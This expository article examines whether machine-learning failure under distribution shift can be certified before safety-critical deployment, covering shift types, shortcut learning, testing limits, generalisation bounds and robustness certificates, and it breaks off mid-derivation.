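# Can the failure of learned models under distribution shift be certified before safety-critical deployment?

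## Distribution shift, brittleness and what a certificate would have to say

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from example data instead of hand-written rules. Developers fit it to one part of the data, test it on a part they held back, and use the test score to predict how it will perform once deployed. The prediction holds only if the conditions of use resemble those in which the data was collected. A difference between the two is called distribution shift.

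In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. On new X-rays from the same two places, it reached an AUC of 0.931, meaning that it ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it about 93% of the time. The same model reached only 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

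Such declines are common enough that *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, treats them as an expected consequence of shift. A harder question is whether anyone can bound the decline before the model is deployed.

Some notation makes the problem exact. Write x for an input, such as an X-ray or a camera frame, and y for the correct output. P is the distribution that the training and test data come from, and Q is the distribution that the model meets in use. The risk of a model f is its expected loss:

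R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(x), y)] and R_Q(f) = E_Q[loss(f(x), y)]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. AUC measures ranking rather than error, but it can also differ between P and Q. A held-out test estimates R_P, whereas patients and pedestrians are exposed to R_Q in deployment.

### Three ways for a distribution to change

The joint distribution of inputs and outputs splits into factors in two ways:

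P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of output y given input x. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, classifies distribution shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the correct output for each input stays the same, so Q(x, y) = Q(x) · P(y | x). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but the model has seen few dark images. A camera that starts to blur has a similar effect.

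In label shift, the classes change in frequency while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same: Q(x, y) = Q(y) · P(x | y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease, then used during an outbreak. If the true share rises to 5%, the overall odds of disease rise by a factor of about 53, and by Bayes' rule the odds for any given X-ray rise by the same factor. An X-ray that indicated a 10% chance of pneumonia before the outbreak would now indicate about an 85% chance.

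*Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* reports a similar case in eye screening. Healthy cases made up about 21% of the test images but 51% of a small clinical trial group, where accuracy was only 64.7%. The researchers rank this change in frequencies as the second cause, after a mistake in the test that let images of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets.

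Concept shift is a change in the correct output for a given input, or in its probability: Q(x, y) = P(x) · Q(y | x). In the pneumonia data, the labelling software that Zech and colleagues used for Mount Sinai marked an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist's report only raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. The same X-ray could therefore count as pneumonia at one hospital and as normal at another. A car that moves from the United States to Britain meets different vehicles and weather, which is covariate shift. It must also drive on the other side of an otherwise identical road, which is concept shift.

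Real distribution shifts rarely involve only one factor. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and about 1% of those from the other two sites. Mount Sinai's patients were also older, and most of its X-rays came from portable machines used on inpatients. Tasche (2026) notes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that critics find pure covariate shift and pure label shift insufficient for common tasks, and analyses a form of shift that combines the two.

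The choice among these descriptions matters because field data usually arrive without correct answers, so they reveal Q(x) but not Q(y | x). A run of cloudy-looking X-rays in January could come from an epidemic or a new scanner. Lipton and colleagues state that detecting and correcting a shift from unlabeled data is impossible without some assumption about what changed.

### Brittleness and shortcuts

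A model is brittle if its error rises greatly after a shift that a competent person would barely notice or would handle. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) calls a component brittle if it works well within some bounds and breaks easily outside them. Lohn doubts that deep neural networks fit either half of this description. He argues that they err too often for critical systems even within the bounds, and that outside them performance declines smoothly, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's.

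A smooth decline in performance offers little reassurance if it is steep, and the steepness varies. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, found lower performance on outside data in all six. One model's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. Another model correctly cleared 94% of patients without the condition at first, but only 70% in a new group of elderly trauma patients.

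The usual cause of brittleness is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it fell to random guessing because it had learned location instead of shape.

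No test set drawn from P, however large, could have exposed this. Let f be a rule that classifies by shape and g a rule that classifies by location. Under P the two give the same answer on every picture, so R_P(f) = R_P(g). Under a Q in which shapes appear anywhere, f still works but g is right only half the time. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) defines a shortcut as a solution that performs well on the training distribution but has far higher loss on another distribution than the best available solution does. More data of the same kind does not help much, because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, very large datasets still contain systematic biases.

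In the pneumonia study, the shortcut was the hospital each X-ray came from. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient reaches an AUC of 0.861 on the joint test. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from those two sites. A metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most other regions were enough on their own.

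To test whether the pneumonia model exploited this, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on the internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the internal test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

Much of the apparent drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana arose because the original score was too high. When the same model was tested on one hospital at a time, so that knowing the hospital could not help it rank patients, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its Indiana score is no worse than these, although Indiana had only 39 positive cases, so the true figure there could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

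Newer and larger models have the same problem. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten large networks that turn microscope images of tissue into lists of numbers used to build diagnostic tools. Among the 50 images each network treated as most similar to a given image, they divided the number that matched it in cancer type by the number that matched it in hospital. Only one of the ten networks had more matches in cancer type than in hospital, with a ratio of 1.2.

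A network can encode which hospital an image came from without a diagnostic tool using that information, so they also traced the errors of a simple classifier that copies the label of the nearest images. If hospitals made no difference, about a fifth of the images that led to a wrong answer would come from the patient's own hospital. For the worst network, the share was above 95% among the closest of these images.

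According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues later evaluated 20 such networks and found that none was fully robust and that correcting both the stain colours and the networks' output did not remove the drop in performance between hospitals. The problem was still under study in July 2026, when *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) used ten networks and a benchmark that draws on 34 medical centres.

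All of these are natural shifts, which arise from equipment, patients, weather or habit independently of the model. An adversarial attack is a change designed to make a particular model fail, and it is often too small for a person to see. Because the attacker looks for the worst input, low average error under natural shift does not protect against such an attack.

### Two meanings of "certify"

In mathematics, a certificate is a proven upper bound on risk that holds for every distribution or input in a specified set, sometimes with a specified confidence. In law and engineering, certification is an approval. *Article 1* (2018), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's text of the opening articles of the EU's civil aviation regulation, defines it as recognition, "based on an appropriate assessment", that a product or organisation complies with the applicable requirements.

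In practice, people use the word "certification" more loosely still. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the French aerospace, rail and car industries, applies it even where no outside authority takes part. The paper describes one route to railway approval, which is to show that a new system adds no risk compared with a similar existing one. A UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in 2026, uses a competent human driver as the standard and calls for evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads (UN News, 2026).

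An authority can approve a system with no theorem in hand. A theorem, for its part, can be correct and cover far too little to justify an approval. The two meet only if the mathematical statement is about the conditions that the authority cares about, and its general form shows what that would take:

For every Q in the set U, R_Q(f) ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

The uncertainty set U contains the distributions (or single inputs) that the certificate covers. ε is the highest risk it allows, and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong because it was based on an unlucky sample. An ordinary held-out test fits this form, with P as the only member of U. Work such as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) tries to bound R_Q by R_P plus a measure of the shift, which makes U the set of all distributions within some distance of P.

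The practical value of any such statement depends on whether the description of U is precise, whether deployment will stay inside U, and whether ε is small enough for the intended use.

A small example shows how a sound proof can fail in practice. Let U be the set of all pure label shifts away from P, which change how often each class occurs but not the distribution of inputs within it. The model's error rate within each class then stays fixed. R_Q is a weighted average of those rates, so the largest of them is a certified upper bound on R_Q for every Q in U.

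*NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on compact networks for medical images, describes a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna. The model detected 45.2% of melanomas there, so the certificate's ε could be no lower than 54.8%, the share it missed, and no clinic would accept that. In Barcelona the model detected 18.6%. Under pure label shift the detection rate would have stayed at about 45%, so Barcelona was almost certainly outside U and the certificate would not have applied there.

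### The operational design domain

Engineers specify U as an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from the driving-automation standard SAE J3016, and lists environment, geography and time of day among the limits a domain may include. One example in Standardland's *ODD* is a vehicle that drives only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes aviation's use of the idea for learned components. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* gives the domain as unlimited for a car that can drive anywhere, so in that case the domain does not narrow U.

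Under guidance from the University of York, a developer must then show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and responds by reaching a safe state or handing over to a driver. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, the remedy may be to narrow them.

A model may not have learned every part of the domain specified for it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may include too few pictures of that sign for the model to learn it. Even with adequate data, the training settings that give the best overall score can leave a particular sign unlearned.

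A list of conditions also does not fix a distribution. Driving in daylight at under 25 miles per hour includes an empty road on a Sunday and the same road as a school lets out, and the risk may differ between them. A list also includes only the conditions somebody thought of. "Frontal chest X-rays" would have been a sensible domain for the pneumonia model, and the Indiana images fall inside it. Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with light and dark reversed, and Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

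The loss that ε bounds has to reflect the harm each mistake does, because plain error rate counts all mistakes equally. In *NeuroPlast*, accuracy fell by similar amounts on outside data for a chest X-ray model (from 97.9% to 79.5%) and a skin-cancer model (from 81.7% to 65.2%). The chest model still detected 99.4% of pneumonias, and its errors were mostly false alarms, but the skin model missed more than four in five melanomas.

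The failure rate may also need to be very small. Lohn considered a classifier that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If every wrong answer counts as a failure, the classifier must be right 99.999997% of the time to fail only once in a thousand hours, the loosest rate he lists for any of aviation's assurance levels. The best image classifiers of 2020 were wrong more than 1% of the time. Few systems would treat every misread image as a failure, and redundant components or a human ready to take over can reduce the reliability required of any one part. Even so, the gap Lohn found was several orders of magnitude before any distribution shift.

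## What a clean test record proves

The most direct evidence that a failure rate is low is a long test without failures. Suppose a model goes through n independent trials, all taken from the conditions in which it will work, and gets every one right. If its failure rate per trial were p, the chance of such a run would be (1 − p)^n, which is never more than e^(−pn). To rule out a rate of p or higher with confidence 1 − δ, the tester needs that chance to be δ or less, and it certainly is if

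n ≥ ln(1/δ) / p

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p clean trials. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, that is 30,000 trials. Lohn's classifier, at ten images a second, would finish them in 50 minutes, although somebody would have to supply 30,000 correct labels. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

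If the model fails once during the test, the number of trials needed for the same 95% confidence rises to about 4.7/p. That confidence level means that a model with a failure rate of p or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the tested model has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below p.

### Rates too low to test

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this formula to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

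That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars killed people at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of driving, with about 96 deaths. Crashes of any kind are far more common, at 190 reported per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that the cars crash no more often than human drivers. But real fleets do crash. Google's cars had 11 crashes in roughly 1.3 million miles up to 2015, and that was too little driving to determine how their injury and death rates compared with those of human drivers.

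Engineers had faced the same difficulty with aircraft software a generation earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the most frequently quoted requirement as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a single system has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many systems.

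In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure per billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years. They then asked whether better statistical methods could shorten the wait.

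One candidate was the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers fix its bugs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the share of inputs on which a program failed fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program met the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it reduces the failure rate less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

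Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the three versions. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the failure probability could be as high as 1% per hour.

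Testing cannot establish independence at these rates either, because the tester would have to wait for joint failures to occur. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are hard, and separate teams tend to get the same ones wrong. Neural networks trained on the same data have even more in common than programs written by separate teams. Two pneumonia models that had both learned to recognise the hospital would tend to be wrong about the same patients.

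Littlewood and Strigini also approached the question from the side of belief. Take an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches a system run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability this observer should give to a further t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

By this formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 95% chance of running another 50 without failure and an even chance of running another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, it must already have been observed for a billion.

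According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for software in the most critical class, but elsewhere acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The limit these arguments set depends on how often a system acts and how quickly engineers can test it. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that acts once a month, and can be tested at ten trials a second, needs only 16 days of testing to meet the same target. The target allows this system a far higher chance of failure per action than one that acts ten times a second. An emergency shutdown system is closer to this case than a car's perception system, which processes images continuously.

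In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied ever having proposed a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that checks the results could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter, from one failure in 10 million demands for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor to one in a billion for that of a newly proposed reactor.

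### What prior evidence buys

The main reply to this argument is that engineers already know something about a system before it goes on the road, from design reviews, simulations and the history of similar products. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify one, and when the test contains no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior they assumed.

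Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to driving in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended the work in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on the failure rate of any real vehicle. Infinitely many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

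For a test with no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, the rate that the assessor hopes to rule out. After n clean miles, the probability that the true rate is no higher than p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose p is the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, and the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer. If the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that they succeeded, about 69 million clean miles raise the probability to 95%. With 50% prior confidence, it takes 273 million miles, close to what Kalra and Paddock found without a prior. With 10%, it takes about 480 million. Zhao and colleagues stress that 95% confidence calculated without a prior differs in meaning from a 95% probability calculated with one, but people base decisions on both.

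So a good prior can cut the required mileage to a quarter, which matters for cars. Waymo, one of the main developers, had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles by the time of the 2020 paper. A good prior does little for aircraft, because showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours would still take about 750 million failure-free hours, even with the same 90% prior confidence that the system meets a goal 100 times stricter than required.

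The reduction in required test miles is also fragile. Zhao and colleagues suggest a floor of around one death in 10^15 miles, to allow for events such as a catastrophic tyre failure. With that floor, a single death during the test raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because, under the worst prior with this floor, a good car would almost never kill anybody, so one death is strong evidence that the car is bad.

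Much then depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues base it mainly on safety subsystems, such as a simple monitor that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. In that case the prior confidence comes largely from the equipment around the learned model rather than the model itself. Another source is the share of similar systems that turned out to be as safe as intended. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed after n successes in n attempts, so 90% would take eight comparable systems, all successful. Confirming that all eight met the goal would mean solving the original testing problem for each one.

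Staged deployment, a more modest use of the method, seems easier to defend. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues in which developers limit early exposure and rely on predictions over a limited future period. Each stage without failures then supports somewhat greater exposure in the next. This controls risk during deployment but does not demonstrate the final failure rate beforehand.

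Salako and Muhammad warn against relying on incomplete test records. In their example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that shows only "four failures" doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. They prove that an assessor who tries to be cautious with such a log can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

A clean record is also weaker evidence after retraining, because it belongs to the old version. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make ordinary software. Retraining a network may change its response to any input. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the new version as having its own unknown failure rate. The old record counts as evidence about that rate only as far as the assessor can justify a link between the two versions.

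### Trials from the wrong conditions

The arithmetic so far assumes that the trials come from the conditions of use. It bounds R_P, and it bounds R_Q only if Q equals P.

Suppose that 5% of the scenes a car meets are of a kind absent from the test, and that the model fails on one in ten of those. Write r for its failure rate on all other scenes. Then

R_Q = 0.95 · r + 0.05 · 0.1 ≥ 0.005

Even if r is zero, the car fails on at least 0.5% of scenes. A tester with 30,000 clean trials would have claimed less than 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of 50. Three billion clean trials of the same kind would not have helped. About 600 trials from real roads would have produced at least one failure 95% of the time. (A kind of scene that is present but rare is a milder case, since only its own few trials are evidence about it.)

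It is easy to overlook the conditions under which test miles are driven. When Kalra and Paddock's report came out, a member of an engineering mailing list remarked that its graph required only about a million miles to match the human crash rate, or 100 cars driving for a year. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* that the miles must cover the same range and frequency of conditions as those of the comparable human fleet. Test cars that keep to dry suburban streets do not meet that requirement, however far they drive.

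Littlewood and Strigini had made this point about software in general. They wrote that reliability is a property of a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict the failure rate in another. They could not say how to measure the difference between two environments in a way that would help with that prediction.

The same formula applies if a developer tries to close the gap by collecting every kind of scene. The first sight of an unfamiliar kind of scene then counts as a "failure" of the collection. To show that such scenes turn up less than once in a billion hours, the developer needs about 3 billion hours of recordings without one.

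### Bounds from the training data

A test needs data that the developers held back from training. Learning theorists have also tried to bound a model's true risk from its performance on the training data. Training error alone is a poor guide, because a flexible enough model can memorise its examples, so a generalisation bound adds a penalty for flexibility. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that Europe's aviation regulator asks for quantifiable bounds of this kind.

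The classic version measures flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs for which some model in the family can reproduce every possible assignment of two labels. With n independent training examples from P, and n larger than d, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every model f in the family at once:

R_P(f) ≤ training error of f + √[(d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n]

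For common kinds of neural network, d grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If d is 7 million, the added term is about 1.3 with 7 million examples. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless, which researchers call "vacuous". With a billion examples, the term is still 0.22, which adds 22 percentage points to the training error.

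The bound is so loose because it covers every model in the family, including those that memorise. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") depends instead on how far training moves a probability distribution over models, which the theorist fixes before seeing the data. If training moves it little, the bound can be far tighter, but it applies to the average risk of models drawn from the final distribution. By compressing trained networks, researchers have brought such bounds below 1 even for some large networks, but nowhere near one in a billion.

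For a finished model, a held-out test is usually more useful than a generalisation bound. With 10,000 fresh examples, a standard inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, whatever the size of the network. Generalisation bounds are more useful earlier, when developers are choosing a design or cannot spare data for testing.

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, reports four bounds on the gap between training error and true error for networks on three aviation tasks. One network transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, another finds dents in aircraft from photographs, and the third imitates ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones whose correct outputs are already laid out in large tables. For each network, the report gives the bounds computed from the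 design alone and again after training.

| Network | Parameters | Bounds before training | Bounds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcription | 310 million | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |
| Damage inspection | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Collision avoidance | about 13,000 | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

In EASA's *MLEAP*, every bound for speech and damage inspection was vacuous. *MLEAP* estimates that tight ones would take more than a billion training examples. The collision-avoidance network is tiny by comparison and had a huge supply of data, so its bounds were small. *MLEAP* concludes in its executive summary that bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones.

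Even the good result needs careful interpretation. After retraining one of the collision-avoidance networks, the team computed nine bounds for it, and five were above 1. A developer may rely on the smallest bound, provided that the stated confidence accounts for having tried all nine.

A small bound on this network's loss also does not limit how often it gives the wrong instruction. The network estimates a score for each possible manoeuvre, and the drone takes the one with the lowest score. Two scores can differ by as little as 1%, so a slight error in the estimates can make the drone turn the wrong way.

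The MLEAP team adds that the theory depends on strong assumptions about how representative the data are, and that real data do not satisfy them. Even when the assumptions hold, the VC formula gives the same bound for any two rules from the same family that have equal training error, such as the shape and location rules for stars and moons.

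## What theory can and cannot bound when the distribution changes

The results so far put limits on R_P. To limit R_Q as well, a theorist has to assume some link between the two distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out the standard version for models that choose between two labels. For every model f in a family H,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ · div(P, Q) + λ

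The divergence div(P, Q) is based on the difference between how often two models in H disagree on inputs from P and how often they disagree on inputs from Q. It is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of models, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The term λ is the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) over all models h in H.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On Q, f can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where f and h* disagree. Moving from Q to P changes their rate of disagreement by at most half the divergence. On P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. R_Q(f) is therefore at most R_P(f) plus half the divergence plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s error rates on P and Q.

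A developer can estimate the first two terms before deployment. R_P comes from a held-out test. The divergence requires inputs from Q but no labels, so a hospital could supply archived X-rays before it starts using the model. The developer trains a classifier to tell inputs from P and Q apart. The divergence is near 0 if even the best classifier does no better than chance, and near 2 if it separates the two sets perfectly.

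This estimate is not a certificate, because finding the best classifier is computationally intractable even for linear rules. Any classifier the developer trains gives only a lower bound on the divergence, and a certificate needs an upper bound.

The samples also have to be enormous. Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea with a linear model that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative from the counts of 1,600 words and phrases. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each product, the allowance for sampling error in their theorem comes to about 9.7, which makes the bound vacuous. Reducing the allowance to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews of each product. They ranked products by a rough estimate of the divergence instead of calculating the bound, and more distant products gave higher errors. But for a model trained on book or DVD reviews and used on clothing reviews, the distance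 alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss.

In medical imaging the divergence can be close to its maximum. If the family includes networks like the one that identified the hospital in the pneumonia study, half the divergence between Mount Sinai and the NIH is almost 1, so this term alone makes the bound useless.

λ is a different kind of problem. It includes the error of h* on Q, which nobody can measure without labels from Q. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, a developer with enough of those labels would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. For the reviews they treated λ as negligible, since words of praise are much the same for a novel and a deep fryer. That is a reasonable judgement about reviews, but the data did not establish it. Mount Sinai's looser standard for labelling pneumonia would raise λ without changing a single pixel.

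### Two labellings that fit the same data

A better algorithm cannot remove the need for such a judgement. Suppose 30% of the inputs in use are images from a new scanner, of a kind that P never produces. Two labellings, f₁ and f₂, could assign the same label to every input P can produce and opposite labels to every image from the new scanner. Both would fit the training data equally well, and unlabelled images from Q could not distinguish between them, however many the developer collected.

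A predictor h has to give some answer for each new image, and that answer is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. Its two possible error rates therefore satisfy

R_Q(h) if f₁ is true + R_Q(h) if f₂ is true ≥ 0.30

and at least one of them is 15% or more. Tossing a coin for each new image gives an expected error of 15% either way, if h is perfect elsewhere. Choosing f₁ gives either 0% or 30%.

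Covariate shift holds throughout this example because the true labelling, whichever it is, is the same in training and in use. The assumption that only the inputs change therefore does not bound the model's error where there is no training data.

The 30% can appear in either the divergence term of the bound or λ. If H contains both labellings, half the divergence is at least 0.3, which would warn a developer who could compute it. If H contains only f₁, the divergence can be zero. If f₂ is then the true labelling, the 30% is in λ, where unlabelled data cannot reveal it.

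*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves two general results of this kind. Under covariate shift, neither a small λ nor a small divergence is enough on its own to guarantee low error on Q. In both cases, for any learning method and any sample sizes, some labelling gives the method an error of at least 50% on Q with probability at least one half. By the bound above, a small λ and a small divergence are enough together, so the covariate shift assumption is not needed.

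One of the paper's examples puts all the inputs on a line. Training inputs occupy the odd positions and have the label 0, while inputs in use occupy the even positions and have the label 1. If each model is a single cut-off on the line, no two models disagree much more often on the even positions than on the odd ones, so the divergence is tiny. But the model that is perfect in training is wrong on nearly everything in use. The two sets of inputs never overlap in this example, but according to the paper, the result would still hold with a very small probability of seeing the missing positions.

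They also tested reweighting, a common remedy for covariate shift that gives more weight to training examples resembling the inputs in use. In one version of their example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the model answers 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Training inputs are spread evenly, and the correct label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. In use, all the inputs lie above 0.9. Training error is lowest with a cut-off of 0.7, which makes the model wrong on every input in use. Reweighting removes this error by moving the cut-off to 1. But the developer would see the same data if the correct label above 0.9 had since changed to 0, and reweighting would then turn a model that is always right in use into one that is always wrong.

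Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. It also describes settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from Q, which often cost much less than labelled ones. Practical methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data depend on similar assumptions.

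### Certificates for a stated set of shifts

A theorist can avoid λ by fixing in advance how far Q may lie from P and finding the worst case within that limit. The uncertainty set U becomes a ball around P, whose radius the developer has to choose. Here the distance is between joint distributions of inputs and labels, so concept shift and changes in the inputs both count toward it.

Take a model with 1% error on P. Three simple ways to define U give three certificates.

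Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. One such event is that the model is wrong, so if the total variation is at most 0.05, an error rate of 1% can rise to no more than 6%. The earlier example of a car for which 5% of scenes are unfamiliar is a shift of this size, so the 6% limit would hold even if the model failed on every unfamiliar scene.

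The chi-square divergence uses the ratio w = Q(x, y)/P(x, y), which compares how often a case occurs in use and in training. The divergence, χ², is the average of (w − 1)² under P. Because w averages 1 under P,

R_Q − R_P = E_P[(w − 1) · (loss − R_P)] ≤ √(χ² · variance of the loss)

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. At 1% error, the variance of the loss is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. If χ² is at most 0.5, the increase is at most √(0.5 × 0.0099), about 7 percentage points, and R_Q is at most about 8%.

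For the third certificate, suppose that any group making up at least 10% of P could become the whole of Q, as might happen if a clinic serves only elderly patients. In the worst case, the group is exactly 10% of P and contains all of the model's errors, so the error rate on Q is 0.01/0.10, or 10%. For a group that makes up 1% of P, the same calculation gives 100%.

None of these figures can be improved without further assumptions, since some Q in each set reaches the limit. But they cover different shifts, and the chi-square and subgroup certificates cover only changes in how often cases that P already produces occur. If a new camera produces images unlike any in training, χ² is infinite and the images belong to no subgroup of P.

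### Black-box models and the Hellinger distance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, developed a certificate of this kind for large networks. Their measure is the Hellinger distance, ρ, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cases in common:

ρ² = 1 − Σ √(P(x, y) · Q(x, y))

For error rates, their result has a simple geometric form. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities make a vector of length 1, because their squares add up to 1. The angle θ between the vectors for P and Q satisfies cos θ = 1 − ρ². Now split P's vector into a part for the cases that the model gets right and a part for those it gets wrong. The squared length of the wrong part is R_P, so the vector makes an angle φ with the "right" directions, where sin² φ = R_P. Q's vector is at most θ further away, which gives

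R_Q ≤ sin²(φ + θ)

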